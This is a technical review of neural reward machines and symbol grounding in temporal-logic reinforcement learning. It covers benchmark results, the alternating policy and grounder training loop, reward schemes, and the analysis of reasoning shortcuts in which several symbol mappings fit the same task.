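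The gradient never has to pass through the logic, but the reasoning module has to pick one explanation even when several fit the reward. In the two-step episode, the grounder's most probable trace is "gem, door". If a reward arrives, that is also the only possible explanation, and abduction produces the same labels as the exact method. If no reward arrives, the module has to choose a different trace. The most probable trace without a reward is "door, door", with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A module that chose by probability would train the grounder to label the first image "door" with full confidence, although the probability of "door" given the missing reward is only 0.43. The soft labels of the matrix layer preserve this uncertainty.

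Umili and colleagues cite results in which abductive training converged to the intended symbols, but those problems had no time dimension. None of the tests described next includes an abductive method, so how well it would do on temporal formulas is unknown.

### What the tests measure

An agent's symbols can be wrong while its predictions are right, so it matters whether a test checks single images or only whole sequences.

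| Test | Symbols | Training labels | Accuracy reported for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits and Declare, FuzzyDFA version | 2 | one per sequence | sequences and single images |
| Digits and Declare, DeepDFA version | 2 | one per sequence | sequences only |
| Driving images, NeSyA | 3 to 5 | one per sequence | sequences only |
| CAVIAR videos, NeSyA and DeepDFA | 9 | one per frame | events only |
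| Digits and clothing, ∂LTLf | 2 to 8 | one per sequence | sequences and single images |

In all of these tests, the researchers fixed the dataset before training, so no agent chose the images and the grounder's mistakes did not affect the data it received next.

### Handwritten digits and Declare formulas

The Declare framework, the origin of the one-symbol assumption, also supplies about twenty standard LTLf formulas, such as "if a occurs, b must eventually follow". Umili and colleagues used them to test FuzzyDFA, representing the two symbols with handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset. They generated every trace of length 1 to 4, trained on half of them, and tested on the other half with unseen images. The grounder learned to classify single images with high accuracy without any image labels. FuzzyDFA also classified sequences more accurately than a network with the same image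 classifier followed by an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. These results come from the best eight of ten runs for each configuration.

Umili and colleagues used a harder test for DeepDFA. They trained on all traces of length 1 to 5, only 62 per formula, and tested on traces of length 10 and 15. DeepDFA clearly beat FuzzyDFA at both test lengths and did slightly better than NeSyA. The purely neural models did worse.

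These averages cover only the seven runs out of ten with the highest training accuracy for each method and formula. Selecting runs this way is reasonable when choosing a model to deploy, since it doesn't use the test data, but it hides how often training got stuck. The researchers also report only sequence accuracy. One of the Declare formulas forbids a and b from occurring in the same sequence and treats the two symbols alike, so a grounder that calls every zero a one and every one a zero would score 100% on it.

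### Surveillance videos

The surveillance videos with nine propositions, mentioned earlier, come from CAVIAR, a collection of staged recordings. A three-state automaton uses the propositions to determine whether the two people are meeting, moving together or doing neither. Manginas and colleagues designed the test, and Umili and colleagues repeated it with DeepDFA. The test uses eight training videos and three test videos, which average 411 frames. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three events and averages the results.

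| Method | Trainable parameters | Best test F1 (± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepDFA | 258,884 | 0.85 ± 0.11 |
| NeSyA | 258,884 | 0.85 ± 0.20 |
| CNN-Transformer | 2,659,767 | 0.78 ± 0.14 |
| CNN-LSTM | 399,683 | 0.56 ± 0.21 |

The CNN-Transformer and CNN-LSTM use the same kind of image network but receive no automaton. The text of the *DeepDFA* paper gives 0.75 as the maximum for these neural models, but its table lists 0.78.

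The gap of 0.07 between the best neural model and the two automaton methods is smaller than any of the standard deviations. Each entry also comes from the best of three learning rates, chosen by test score because the dataset was too small for a separate validation set. At the lowest learning rate the order changes, with NeSyA scoring 0.81, the Transformer 0.78 and DeepDFA 0.73. Manginas and colleagues advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

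The test is also easier than it sounds. Every frame has an event label, so the learner never has to trace an error far back in time. The researchers generated these labels by running the automaton on the true activities, which guarantees that the rule fits the data perfectly. Human annotators sometimes disagreed with the automaton about when an event began or ended, but their event labels weren't used. CAVIAR also includes human labels for activities such as walking and running, so the researchers could have checked the grounder directly, but both papers give scores only for the events.

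### LTLZinc and the ∂LTLf comparison

Lorello and colleagues built LTLZinc to generate harder tests. It combines an LTLf formula with constraints between several images at the same step, such as "all three digits are different", and draws the images from any labeled collection. They released six sequence classification tasks that use handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The data include labels at every level, from single images to automaton states and whole sequences.

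According to Andreoni and colleagues, the LTLZinc training procedure uses all of these labels and first trains the grounder on labeled images. This makes training more reliable, but it supplies most of what the grounder should have to learn in a grounding test. For their comparison, they removed the constraints between images and kept only the sequence label.

Each of their sequences has three parallel streams of images. The specification joins one to four Declare patterns with "and", and every pattern adds two symbols. Each dataset has 1,000 sequences of 2 to 10 steps, with 800 used for training. They tried two groups of patterns on each of the two image collections and averaged all ten runs of every method. The table shows the results for eight symbols, averaged over the four settings. Random guessing would get 12.5% of the images right.

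| Method | Single images | Whole sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∂LTLf, product logic | 89% | 96% |
| FuzzyDFA, cross-entropy loss | 89% | 96% |
| NeSyA | 88% | 96% |
| ∂LTLf, Łukasiewicz logic | 38% | 88% |
| ∂LTLf, Gödel logic, and T-ILR | 20% | 86% |
| FuzzyDFA, original loss | 20% | 87% |
| Transformer, no formula | 19% | 88% |
| GRU (recurrent network), no formula | 17% | 85% |

Sequence accuracy is a poor guide to symbol accuracy. The Transformer classified 88% of the sequences correctly but named only 19% of the images correctly, as expected, since nothing connects its internal categories to the intended names. ∂LTLf with Gödel logic had the formula, yet it still misnamed four out of five images at 86% sequence accuracy. This is probably partly because most random sequences break at least one of four rules, so a model can score well by nearly always answering "violated". In a separate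 experiment with more balanced labels and eight symbols, Gödel logic classified only 50% to 57% of the sequences correctly, which is close to chance.

The two FuzzyDFA rows also cast doubt on an earlier result. On 30-step sequences of their driving images, Manginas and colleagues found that FuzzyDFA reached 98% on the simplest pattern but only 55% and 50% on the two harder ones, where NeSyA reached 94% and 97%. They attributed the difference to probability being a better basis than fuzzy logic. However, they used the original FuzzyDFA code with minimal changes. Andreoni and colleagues tested a version that keeps the fuzzy transitions but rescales the state values at each step and uses a cross-entropy loss. With eight symbols, its symbol accuracy was 89%, compared with 20% for the original, and the new loss accounted for most of the improvement. FuzzyDFA may therefore have done worse than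 NeSyA more because of its loss function than because of fuzzy logic.

With product logic and a suitable loss, the approximate methods were about as accurate as the exact one. This is surprising because the fuzzy values can be far from the true probabilities, and Andreoni and colleagues do not settle why it happens. They suggest comparing the gradients each method produces from the same grounder outputs. They did not include DeepDFA in their comparison, although it uses the same recursion as NeSyA.

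### Speed and long sequences

The clearest advantage of ∂LTLf is speed. With eight symbols and short sequences, its logic takes 0.05 to 0.07 seconds per pass through the data, while FuzzyDFA takes 2 to 5 seconds and NeSyA takes 5 to 10. These times exclude building the automaton, which ∂LTLf doesn't need. Going from six symbols to eight made NeSyA 4 to 12 times slower, because the automaton grows much faster than the formula.

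Andreoni and colleagues also varied the sequence length from 20 to 200 steps while keeping the formula fixed. With four symbols, all three methods named about 98% of the images correctly at every length. With eight symbols and 200 steps, ∂LTLf named 95.6% correctly at 1.6 seconds per pass, NeSyA 95.0% at 33 seconds, and FuzzyDFA 92.2% at 24 seconds. Length alone is evidently not an obstacle when the data contain a good mix of satisfied and violated examples.

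An agent could not benefit from this speed advantage directly. ∂LTLf returns one number for how well a sequence satisfies the formula, which is enough to train a grounder. But the policy also needs the machine-state belief at every step, and computing that belief requires the automaton.

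## Training the classifier and the policy in one loop

Unlike the models in the tests above, an agent has to collect its own episodes, using a policy that relies on the still untrained grounder. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili and colleagues handle this circular dependence by alternating between training the policy and training the grounder on the same experience.

### The algorithm

Before the first episode, the designer writes the task into the machine's matrices, which stay fixed, and gives the grounder random weights. The loop then has six steps:

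1. Start an episode with the belief q(0), which puts all the probability on the machine's start state.
2. Give each new observation to the grounder and use its symbol probabilities to update the belief.
3. Join the belief to features of the observation, give the combined vector to the policy, and take the action it selects.
4. Store the observation and the reward that came with it. Every few steps, update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
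5. After a fixed number of episodes, refit the grounder. Run the stored observations through the grounder and the machine, compare the predicted rewards with the stored ones, and change the grounder's weights to reduce the cross-entropy.
6. Compute all later beliefs with the refitted grounder and return to step 1, keeping the current policy.

In the grid world, the policy receives the image features plus six numbers, one for each machine state. If the grounder is good, these numbers solve the corridor problem, because the belief is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) at the start and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) when the robot returns with the pickaxe.

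All the single-task experiments use Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) for step 4. A2C trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return V(x) that the agent can expect from an input x, which here contains both the picture and the belief. After n steps, A2C computes the advantage

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(xₙ) − V(x₀)

A positive advantage means the agent did better than the critic predicted. The update makes the agent's recent actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The critic's estimate moves toward the observed outcome.

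Each run in the 2024 experiments lasted 10,000 episodes, with a policy update every 5 steps and a grounder refit every 120 episodes, or 83 refits per run. Each refit made up to 100 passes through the data. If an episode lasts 30 steps, the policy gets about 720 updates between refits. More frequent refits would give the policy better symbols sooner but would also change its inputs more often.

The actor and the critic each have three fully connected layers of 120 units. For images, a network with two convolutional layers extracts the policy's features, and the grounder is a separate network of the same design with one softmax output per symbol.

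The policy learns to obtain rewards, while the grounder learns to predict those same rewards. It seems wise to prevent the policy's loss from changing the grounder. Otherwise, the grounder might learn to produce any outputs that help the policy choose actions, whether or not they match the names in the transition table.

### How each half depends on the other

A poor policy collects uninformative data. At first the robot wanders at random, and most of its pictures show empty cells because it has to cross several of them between items. Some symbols also have no effect until others have occurred. In the grid world's transition table, "door" and "empty" lead to the same next state everywhere except in state 3, where the robot has visited both items and stepping on the door completes the task. So until the robot first completes the task, it has no evidence that distinguishes the door from an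 empty cell.

In the online experiment in *Visual Reward Machines*, the model predicted reward sequences quite accurately from the beginning, but its accuracy on single images peaked only after about 800 of the 1,000 episodes. Umili and colleagues explain that the agent can learn to recognize the door only from successful episodes, which occur only once the policy is good.

A poor grounder in turn misleads the policy. With the earlier grounder that gives every symbol of "gem, then door" a probability of 1/3, the belief that the task is complete reaches 90% after ten steps wherever the robot has been, so it reflects only how many steps have passed. The policy may learn to ignore this belief, or it may learn habits that depend on it. After the first refit, the same three numbers start to carry information about the items, and the policy has to relearn how to use them.

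Experiments with imperfect detectors are separate evidence that labeling errors hurt the policy. In the gold-digging task of *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, every method came close to the best possible return when the labels were perfect. With imperfect labels, rounding to the most likely symbol reduced performance in at least one case, and so did the recursion that treats errors at different steps as independent. A method given the correct dependencies between symbols over time was much more robust. These detectors stayed fixed during training, whereas a grounder's errors change with every refit, which may make it harder for the policy to adapt, although the errors should also shrink.

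The loop can still get started because the stored observations and rewards come from the environment, so a bad grounder cannot corrupt them. If the agent completes the task once by luck in episode 50, that episode can contribute to every later refit. Pannacci and colleagues, who train on many tasks at once, store an episode only if it contains a nonzero reward or if the predicted symbols wrongly indicated that the task was completed or violated.

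### Stale beliefs in a replay buffer

A2C is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from steps the current policy has just taken. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can also learn from old steps, which they store in a replay buffer and sample at random. This often lets them learn from fewer episodes. With a known labeling function, each entry in the buffer contains the picture, the machine state, the action, the reward, and the next picture and machine state, and it stays correct however old it gets.

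With a learned grounder, each entry contains a belief about the machine state instead of the true state, and that belief comes from the grounder the agent had at the time. Refitting the grounder changes the belief that the same pictures would produce, so the old entry becomes stale and can seriously harm training.

Suppose that early in training the robot has visited neither the pickaxe nor the gem, but the grounder has mistaken two empty cells for them. The belief is therefore concentrated on state 3, "both visited". The robot steps on the door and correctly gets no reward because it has no items. The buffer now contains an entry in which a robot with both items steps on the door and earns nothing. Even if the grounder later recognizes every item, the algorithm still learns that the final move of the task is worthless each time it samples this entry.

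A2C avoids the problem because it uses each step immediately and then discards it. The agent refits its grounder between episodes, so no policy update mixes beliefs from two versions of the grounder. Umili and colleagues say in their 2026 work on DeepDFA that off-policy methods are possible in principle but need further refinement, which they leave to future research.

One refinement would be to recompute the stored beliefs after every refit. The buffer would have to keep whole episodes in order, because a belief depends on every observation since the episode began. The extra computation looks modest, since a refit already makes up to 100 passes through the stored images and this would add about one more. The actor's and critic's weights would still reflect updates that used the old grounder's beliefs, as they do in on-policy training.

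### Why invented experience is risky

A known reward machine allows a shortcut in policy learning that Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The machine's table shows what would have happened to the task if the machine had been in any other state at that moment. CRM therefore stores one experience for every machine state u:

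(s, u, a, r_u, s′, u′), where u′ = δ(u, L(s′)) and r_u is the reward for reaching u′

In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent has to bring coffee to an office but arrives there without any. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent learns only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. With CRM, it also learns how to reach the office, which will be useful once it has the coffee. If the machine has eight states, each real step yields eight experiences. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of values still converges to an optimal policy under CRM if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

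The proof assumes that L is correct. If a grounder replaces L, one mistake can create false rewards. Suppose the robot is in state 0 of the grid world and steps on an empty cell that the grounder mislabels as the door. The mistake doesn't affect the real experience, because "door" and "empty" both leave the machine in state 0. But CRM also generates an experience that starts in state 3, where "door" completes the task. The agent then learns that when it has both items, it can earn a reward of 1 by walking to an empty cell.

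A real step comes with a real reward even when the belief is wrong, but the reward in an invented step depends on the predicted symbol, so nothing in the data contradicts a wrong prediction. Invented steps are also useless for training the grounder, because they would only confirm its predictions. Umili and colleagues warn in the DeepDFA paper that invented steps may harm learning unless the grounding is guaranteed to be correct. Using them only for images that the grounder classifies with high confidence would help somewhat, but the grounder can still misclassify some of those images.

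### What sparse and dense rewards reveal

Because the rewards are the grounder's only labels, the reward scheme affects both how easily the policy learns and how much the grounder can learn. The three-item task of Umili and colleagues illustrates the second effect. The agent has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, so lava is a target here, and each of the eight machine states stands for one subset of visited items.

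From a sparse reward for success, we can infer that the last image was one of the three items. We can also infer that the other two items appeared earlier and the last one didn't, because otherwise the reward would have come at a different time. Umili and colleagues say that the reward doesn't reveal which symbols occurred before, which is true apart from this limited information.

The four levels of the dense reward correspond to the number of items still missing. The next table follows one episode of seven steps.

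| Step | True symbol | Sparse reward | Items missing (dense reward) | What the dense reward reveals about this image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | empty | none | 3 | gem or empty |
| 2 | lava | none | 2 | one of the three items |
| 3 | empty | none | 2 | gem, empty, or the item from step 2 |
| 4 | gem | none | 2 | gem, empty, or the item from step 2 |
| 5 | pickaxe | none | 1 | an item different from the one in step 2 |
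| 6 | lava | none | 1 | gem, empty, or an item from step 2 or 5 |
| 7 | door | success | 0 | the one remaining item |

In this episode, dense rewards rule out more traces than sparse rewards do. Five symbols and seven steps allow 78,125 traces. Of these, 8,106 would produce the same sparse rewards as this episode, and only 432 would produce the same dense rewards.

The contrast is greater for failed episodes. If the episode had ended after step 6, sparse rewards would have left 10,165 of the 15,625 possible six-step traces, ruling out only about a third. Dense rewards would have left 432, ruling out more than 97%. This matters early in training, when nearly every episode fails. The dense reward still doesn't show which name belongs to which of the three items, because the task treats the items alike.

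Reward shaping of this kind is a common aid to policy learning. It normally uses a potential, a number Φ(q) for each machine state that is higher closer to the goal. At every step the agent receives the change in potential,

γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding such a term doesn't change which policies are optimal. Umili and colleagues describe each machine state as having its own reward value, as the matrix R requires. If γ is 1, the agent can recover these values by adding up the changes, so both forms give the grounder the same information.

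But computing the dense reward requires the true machine state, and hence the true labels. In the experiments, the simulator provides them. Outside a simulator, a designer who could measure the agent's progress at every step would already have a partial detector for the symbols. Sparse rewards are more realistic in this respect, since a person or a simple check at the end can often determine whether a task succeeded.

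The agent could instead compute the shaping itself from its own belief. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) describes this approach for agents with an imperfect detector. The potential of a belief is the average of the states' potentials, weighted by their probabilities:

Φ(belief) = Σ_q belief(q) Φ(q)

For example, if the three states of "gem, then door" have potentials of 0, 50 and 100, the belief (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has a potential of 45. This works if the detector is reasonably good from the start. With the untrained grounder, which gives every symbol a probability of 1/3, the potential rises to 94 within ten steps whatever the robot does, so the agent would collect nearly all the shaping reward by waiting. The grounder couldn't learn from this reward, because the reward depends only on the grounder's own outputs. Dense rewards can teach the grounder only if they come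 from outside the agent.

### The experiments up to 2024

Three sets of experiments test the loop on single tasks.

| | Visual Reward Machines, 2023 | Neural Reward Machines, 2024 | DeepDFA, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Observations | images | images or positions | images or positions |
| Tasks | 1 | 8, in two classes | two classes |
| Reward | dense | dense | dense and sparse |
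| Compared with | recurrent network | recurrent network, true labels | recurrent network, true labels |

The 2023 experiment used the grid-world task from the running example. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with the grounder refit every 40 episodes. The baseline was A2C with an LSTM, which had to learn what to remember from the rewards alone. Umili and colleagues tried several LSTM sizes and kept the best. The agent with the reward machine earned more reward than the baseline during training, and its rewards rose along with the grounder's accuracy. Umili and colleagues call the results preliminary, which is fair because they come from one task and three runs.

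The 2024 experiments added a second type of observation and a stronger comparison. In the "map" environment, the agent sees only its x and y coordinates, so the grounder has to learn which positions hold which items. In the "image" environment, the agent sees a picture of the grid. Each environment has five symbols. Umili and colleagues chose eight formulas, which this report writes using the letters a to d for items.

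| Sequence tasks | Avoidance tasks |
| --- | --- |
| F a ∧ F b | F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d |
| F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d |

The sequence tasks require the agent to visit items, sometimes in a fixed order. The avoidance tasks also forbid one or two items for the whole episode.

For comparison, one agent used an ordinary reward machine with the true labels. A grounder that learned the labeling function perfectly would make the two systems equivalent, so this agent's performance is the best the method could achieve. The recurrent network shows how well an agent can do by learning from rewards without knowing the task. All three used A2C with the same settings.

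The final performance of the agent with learned symbols fell between that of the recurrent network and that of the agent with true labels. It was often close to the latter, especially when the agent saw positions rather than images. The recurrent network often settled early on a mediocre policy, especially in the avoidance tasks. All these results depend on the dense reward, and the 2024 experiments did not test the agents without it.

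### The 2026 results, with dense and sparse rewards

Umili and colleagues filled this gap in the DeepDFA experiments by running both classes of tasks with both reward schemes. They scaled the rewards so that a perfect episode earns 100 in total. The lowest possible total is 0 in the sequence tasks and −100 in the avoidance tasks.

| Setting | Recurrent network | Learned symbols | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
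| Dense, sequence tasks | lowest | almost 100 | 100 |
| Dense, avoidance tasks | lowest, stuck early | almost 100 | 100 |
| Sparse, sequence tasks | lowest | slightly above the recurrent network | about 70 to 80, then falling |
| Sparse, avoidance tasks | lowest | about 0 | about 0 |

With dense rewards, the earlier findings hold over twice as many runs. The agent with true labels always reaches the maximum. The agent that has to learn what its symbols refer to comes close, and again gets closer with positions than with images.

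With sparse rewards, all three agents do worse. In the sequence tasks, access to the formula hardly helps, because the grounder gets too little feedback to connect the formula to the observations. The agent with true labels, the supposed upper bound, does much better for a while, so missing symbols account for a good part of the gap. But it levels off below the maximum and then loses some of what it has learned.

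In the avoidance setting, the method performs comparably to a reward machine with true labels, as Umili and colleagues report, but neither agent finishes the task. Both end with a total reward of about 0, which means that they have learned only to keep off the forbidden cells. With images, the agent with learned symbols even scored higher than the one with true labels, which surprised the researchers. Since neither learned to reach the goal, the difference is unlikely to reflect better understanding of the task. It may only reflect how quickly or reliably each learned to avoid the forbidden cells.

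The grounder does learn the forbidden symbols in these tasks, because they bring an immediate penalty. The symbols to visit affect the reward only when the agent succeeds, which is rare. Dewidar and Umili (2025) offer a similar explanation in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* for why their agents, which also learn the automaton, gain most over recurrent networks in avoidance tasks.

A rough calculation suggests why the agents stop there. Suppose a task has two targets and two forbidden items, and a randomly moving robot finds the four in random order. It has a one in six chance of reaching both targets before either forbidden item, so its average total is 100/6 − 500/6, or about −67. With only one forbidden item, the chance is one in three and the average is about −33. An agent that stays on empty cells gets 0, which is better in both cases. The policy therefore learns to avoid risk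 long before it learns to finish the task. After that it visits few items, so the grounder can learn little about the targets from new episodes.

Giving the agent the true labels doesn't break this deadlock. The agent then knows which items it has visited, but it still has to find the rest, and with a sparse reward a random policy seldom completes the task even once. Umili and colleagues attribute the failure to exploration and leave advanced exploration strategies out of scope. A dense reward helps partly because the agent receives some reward for reaching the first target, which makes it worth leaving the safe cells.

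### What a high reward implies about the symbols

The test worlds make grounding easier than it would be elsewhere. Pannacci and colleagues point out that the 2024 grid has a fixed layout, so the grounder only has to recognize one particular image for each symbol, such as the picture of the robot on the door's cell. It doesn't have to learn what doors look like in general, so a grounder that succeeds on this grid might fail completely if someone moved the door.

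Beating a recurrent network also doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned what the task's symbols refer to. Dewidar and Umili repeated the 2024 setup without giving the agents the task's automaton. Their agents' "symbols" had no names to begin with, but the agents still generally earned more reward than recurrent networks. Some of the advantage may therefore come from giving the policy a compact memory trained to predict rewards.

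The comparison with true labels is more informative, but it also measures only reward. The published results of the 2024 and 2026 reinforcement learning experiments include the agents' rewards but not the accuracy of their grounders on single images. Only the small 2023 experiment has published results for both.

A policy can earn high reward even when the grounder gives objects the wrong names. In the setting of Parac and colleagues, the labels must preserve enough information about the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode, but their names don't matter. Suppose the grounder in the grid world consistently labels the pickaxe "gem" and the gem "pickaxe". After the robot visits the pickaxe, the belief is always in state 2 instead of state 1, so the policy can learn to go to the gem when the belief is in state 2. It will then collect both items and reach the door as efficiently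 as an agent with the true labels.

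## Swapped and merged symbols: why several groundings fit the same task

Swapping "pickaxe" and "gem" is an example of what researchers who combine neural networks with logic call a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define it in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* as a model that fits the training labels as well as possible but whose concepts (their word for symbols) differ from the true ones.

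For temporal tasks, Umili and colleagues describe a reasoning shortcut as a map α from symbols to symbols. If α(pickaxe) = gem, the grounder labels every pickaxe "gem". The correct grounding is the identity, which maps each symbol to itself. Any other map is a reasoning shortcut if using it to rename the symbols in every training trace leaves all the machine's outputs unchanged.

A swap exchanges names one for one, so different objects keep different names. A merge gives two different objects the same name.

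### Counting the maps that fit

Marconato and colleagues count the maps that fit the data with a formula that, for temporal tasks, becomes

N = Σ_α 1[M(α(x)) = M(x) for every trace x in the data]

M(x) is the sequence of rewards that the machine produces on trace x, and α(x) is the same trace after renaming. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all nⁿ maps for n symbols, so five symbols have 5⁵ = 3,125 maps.

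The identity always fits, so N = 1 means there is no shortcut. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) subtract 1 to count only the wrong maps. Umili and colleagues include the identity, and so do all the counts of temporal tasks below.

The formula assumes that each observation determines its symbol and that each trace determines its rewards. The grid world meets both conditions.

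In the general theory, α can rename a whole combination of concepts at once. The 2026 overview illustrates this with two bits and a label that is 1 when the bits differ. Of the 256 maps from pairs of bits to pairs of bits, 16 preserve every label. If the map must treat each bit separately, only the identity and the map that flips both bits remain. A temporal task is like this second case because the same grounder processes each image in a trace separately, which rules out many shortcuts before training begins.

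### Three counts over five symbols

For a small task, we can get an exact count of the maps that fit by starting with all 3,125 and discarding those that give a wrong reward on some trace.

The first task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, so the trace "pickaxe, lava, door" completes it. A map must therefore give these three objects the three item names in some order, which leaves 3! × 5² = 150 maps. Gem and empty can only be named "gem" or "empty", which reduces the number to 3! × 2² = 24. If the gem were named "door", for example, some trace that visits the gem instead of one of the three items would be counted as complete. Twelve of the 24 maps merge gem and empty by giving them the same name, which doesn't affect this task.

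The second task is the running example: pickaxe and gem in either order, then door, and never lava.

| Traces checked | Maps left |
| --- | --- |
| none | 3,125 |
| each of the five symbols alone | 256 |
| pickaxe, gem, door | 8 |
| the same trace with "empty" in place of each item in turn | 2 |

The first row of checks settles what "lava" refers to, because only lava brings a reward of −1. The successful trace settles "door" and narrows the possible names for the pickaxe and the gem to "pickaxe" and "gem". The last three traces show that an empty cell cannot be labelled as an item. Two maps remain, the identity and the one that swaps the pickaxe and the gem, and no further trace can distinguish them.

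In the third task, the agent only has to avoid lava and cactus, and the other symbols are gem, door and empty. Traces one image long are enough to determine how many maps fit. Each of the two dangerous objects must be named lava or cactus, and each of the three safe ones must be named gem, door or empty, so 2² × 3³ = 108 maps fit. In half of them, the two dangerous objects share a name.

The avoidance task permits this merge because the agent never has to tell the two dangers apart. Merging two items fails in the visiting task, because one item's name would then never appear and the machine could not advance without it. Marconato and colleagues generalize the avoidance count in the 2026 overview, stating that if M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, they multiply the number of fitting maps by Mᴹ.

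A dense reward based on the distance to the goal changes none of these counts.

### Shortcuts that more data removes

A map may also fit only because the data are incomplete. In the 2026 overview's example with handwritten digits, the training set contains just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A model could classify 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training set would rule out this map.

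An agent has the same problem before its first success. Suppose it has seen every possible failed trace of the running example. It then knows which pictures show lava, but 198 of the 3,125 maps still fit. Two of these are the identity and the pickaxe-gem swap. The other 196 never use at least one of the names "pickaxe", "gem" and "door", so they always predict failure, which matches every trace the agent has seen. A single success eliminates all 196.

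More episodes don't help with the swap. Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it fits every possible trace, because it then depends only on the task. The agent should explore more if the shortcut is removable, but if it is unremovable, exploring the same task further won't help the agent learn what the symbols refer to.

An object the agent never encounters is an extreme case of missing data. If the policy learns early to avoid one corner of the grid, the rewards do not constrain how the grounder labels the objects there.

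### Symbols that a formula cannot ground

The first definition of this problem for temporal formulas came a year before the search for unremovable shortcuts. In the FuzzyDFA paper, Umili and colleagues call two symbols indistinguishable if exchanging their truth values in any trace never changes whether the trace satisfies the formula. They illustrate this with instructions for building a small pyramid, where bᵢ means that brick i is in place:

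G(b₀ → (b₁ ∧ b₂))

The top brick, b₀, may be in place only if both lower bricks, b₁ and b₂, are. Exchanging b₁ and b₂ leaves this rule unchanged, so a classifier trained on it can either identify all three bricks correctly, for 100% accuracy on balanced data, or swap the lower two and get only b₀ right, for 33%.

Checking one pair at a time is not enough. Their second example is a gate in which brick 0 rests on brick 2 and brick 1 rests on brick 3:

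G(b₀ → b₂) ∧ G(b₁ → b₃)

Exchanging b₀ and b₁ alone changes the rule, because brick 0 would then need brick 3. If b₂ and b₃ are also exchanged, the rule stays the same, so a classifier that mislabels every brick in this way fits the rule as well as one that labels every brick correctly. Umili and colleagues therefore extend the definition to sets of symbols. They call a set ungroundable if several such replacements, made together, leave the formula's truth value unchanged on every trace.

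A task can have several solutions even when exchanging two names never turns one into another. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each object needs a name and the names must satisfy the task's rules. They prove that if the correct map is the only solution, no exchange of two names turns one solution into another, but the converse is false. In their counterexample, three objects must be named 0, 1 and 2, and each name must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Exchanging any two names in a solution breaks a rule, but two of the three solutions are wrong.

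In a patrol task with the same structure, a robot earns a reward for each move from the red station to the green, green to blue, or blue to red. Rotating the three names preserves every reward, but swapping two of them reverses the direction of the patrol. A designer who tested only swaps of two names would wrongly conclude that the task determines which station each name refers to.

The later definition in *Neural Reward Machines* covers all these cases. Under this definition, a symbol is ungroundable if some map gives it a different name but keeps the formula logically equivalent to the original. The map can be a swap, a rotation or a merge.

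### Searching for unremovable shortcuts

No finite dataset contains every trace, because any trace can be longer. Umili and colleagues get around this with an algorithm that tries longer and longer strings of symbols and stops when further symbols can reveal nothing new:

1. Take every map as a candidate and start with all strings of length one.
2. For each candidate, run the machine on each string and on its renamed version. Discard the candidate if the outputs differ.
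3. Add one symbol to the strings of each surviving candidate, in every possible way.
4. Leave a string as it is if both runs have reached absorbing states, which are states that the machine never leaves.
5. Leave out any new symbol that changes the state in neither run.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no string grows, and return the surviving maps.

Discarding a map early is safe because the machine produces an output at every step, so a map that fails on a short string also fails on every longer string that begins with it. The two stopping rules are also safe. Once both runs are in absorbing states, their outputs can't change, and a symbol that changes neither run's state leads only to cases the shorter string already covers.

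In the running example, strings of length one reduce the 3,125 candidates to 256. Strings of length two remove none, because no trace of two symbols can complete the task. After strings of length three, the remaining candidates are the identity and the swap. The search ends at length five, with strings such as "empty, pickaxe, gem, door, lava".

Umili and colleagues applied the algorithm to the eight formulas from their reinforcement learning experiments, each over five symbols. For comparison, they tested every map by brute force. The table's third column, a further calculation from the formulas, counts only the different ways of naming the symbols that the formula mentions and leaves out confusion among the other symbols.

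| Task | Maps that fit | Ways to name the mentioned symbols | Algorithm | Brute force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F a ∧ F b | 54 | 2 | 0.20 s | 270 s |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 24 | 6 | 1.02 s | 668 s |
| F(a ∧ F b) | 27 | 1 | 0.18 s | 214 s |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 4 | 1 | 0.88 s | 586 s |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c | 8 | 2 | 0.20 s | 416 s |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 8 | 8 | 0.18 s | 432 s |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | 4 | 1 | 0.19 s | 370 s |
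| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 4 | 4 | 0.19 s | 382 s |

The first four tasks, which only require visiting items in any order or in a fixed one, have 27.3 fitting maps on average. The last four, which also forbid one or two items, have 6. Both averages include the identity map. The algorithm took 0.6 seconds on average for the first group and 0.2 seconds for the second, while brute force took 435 and 400 seconds.

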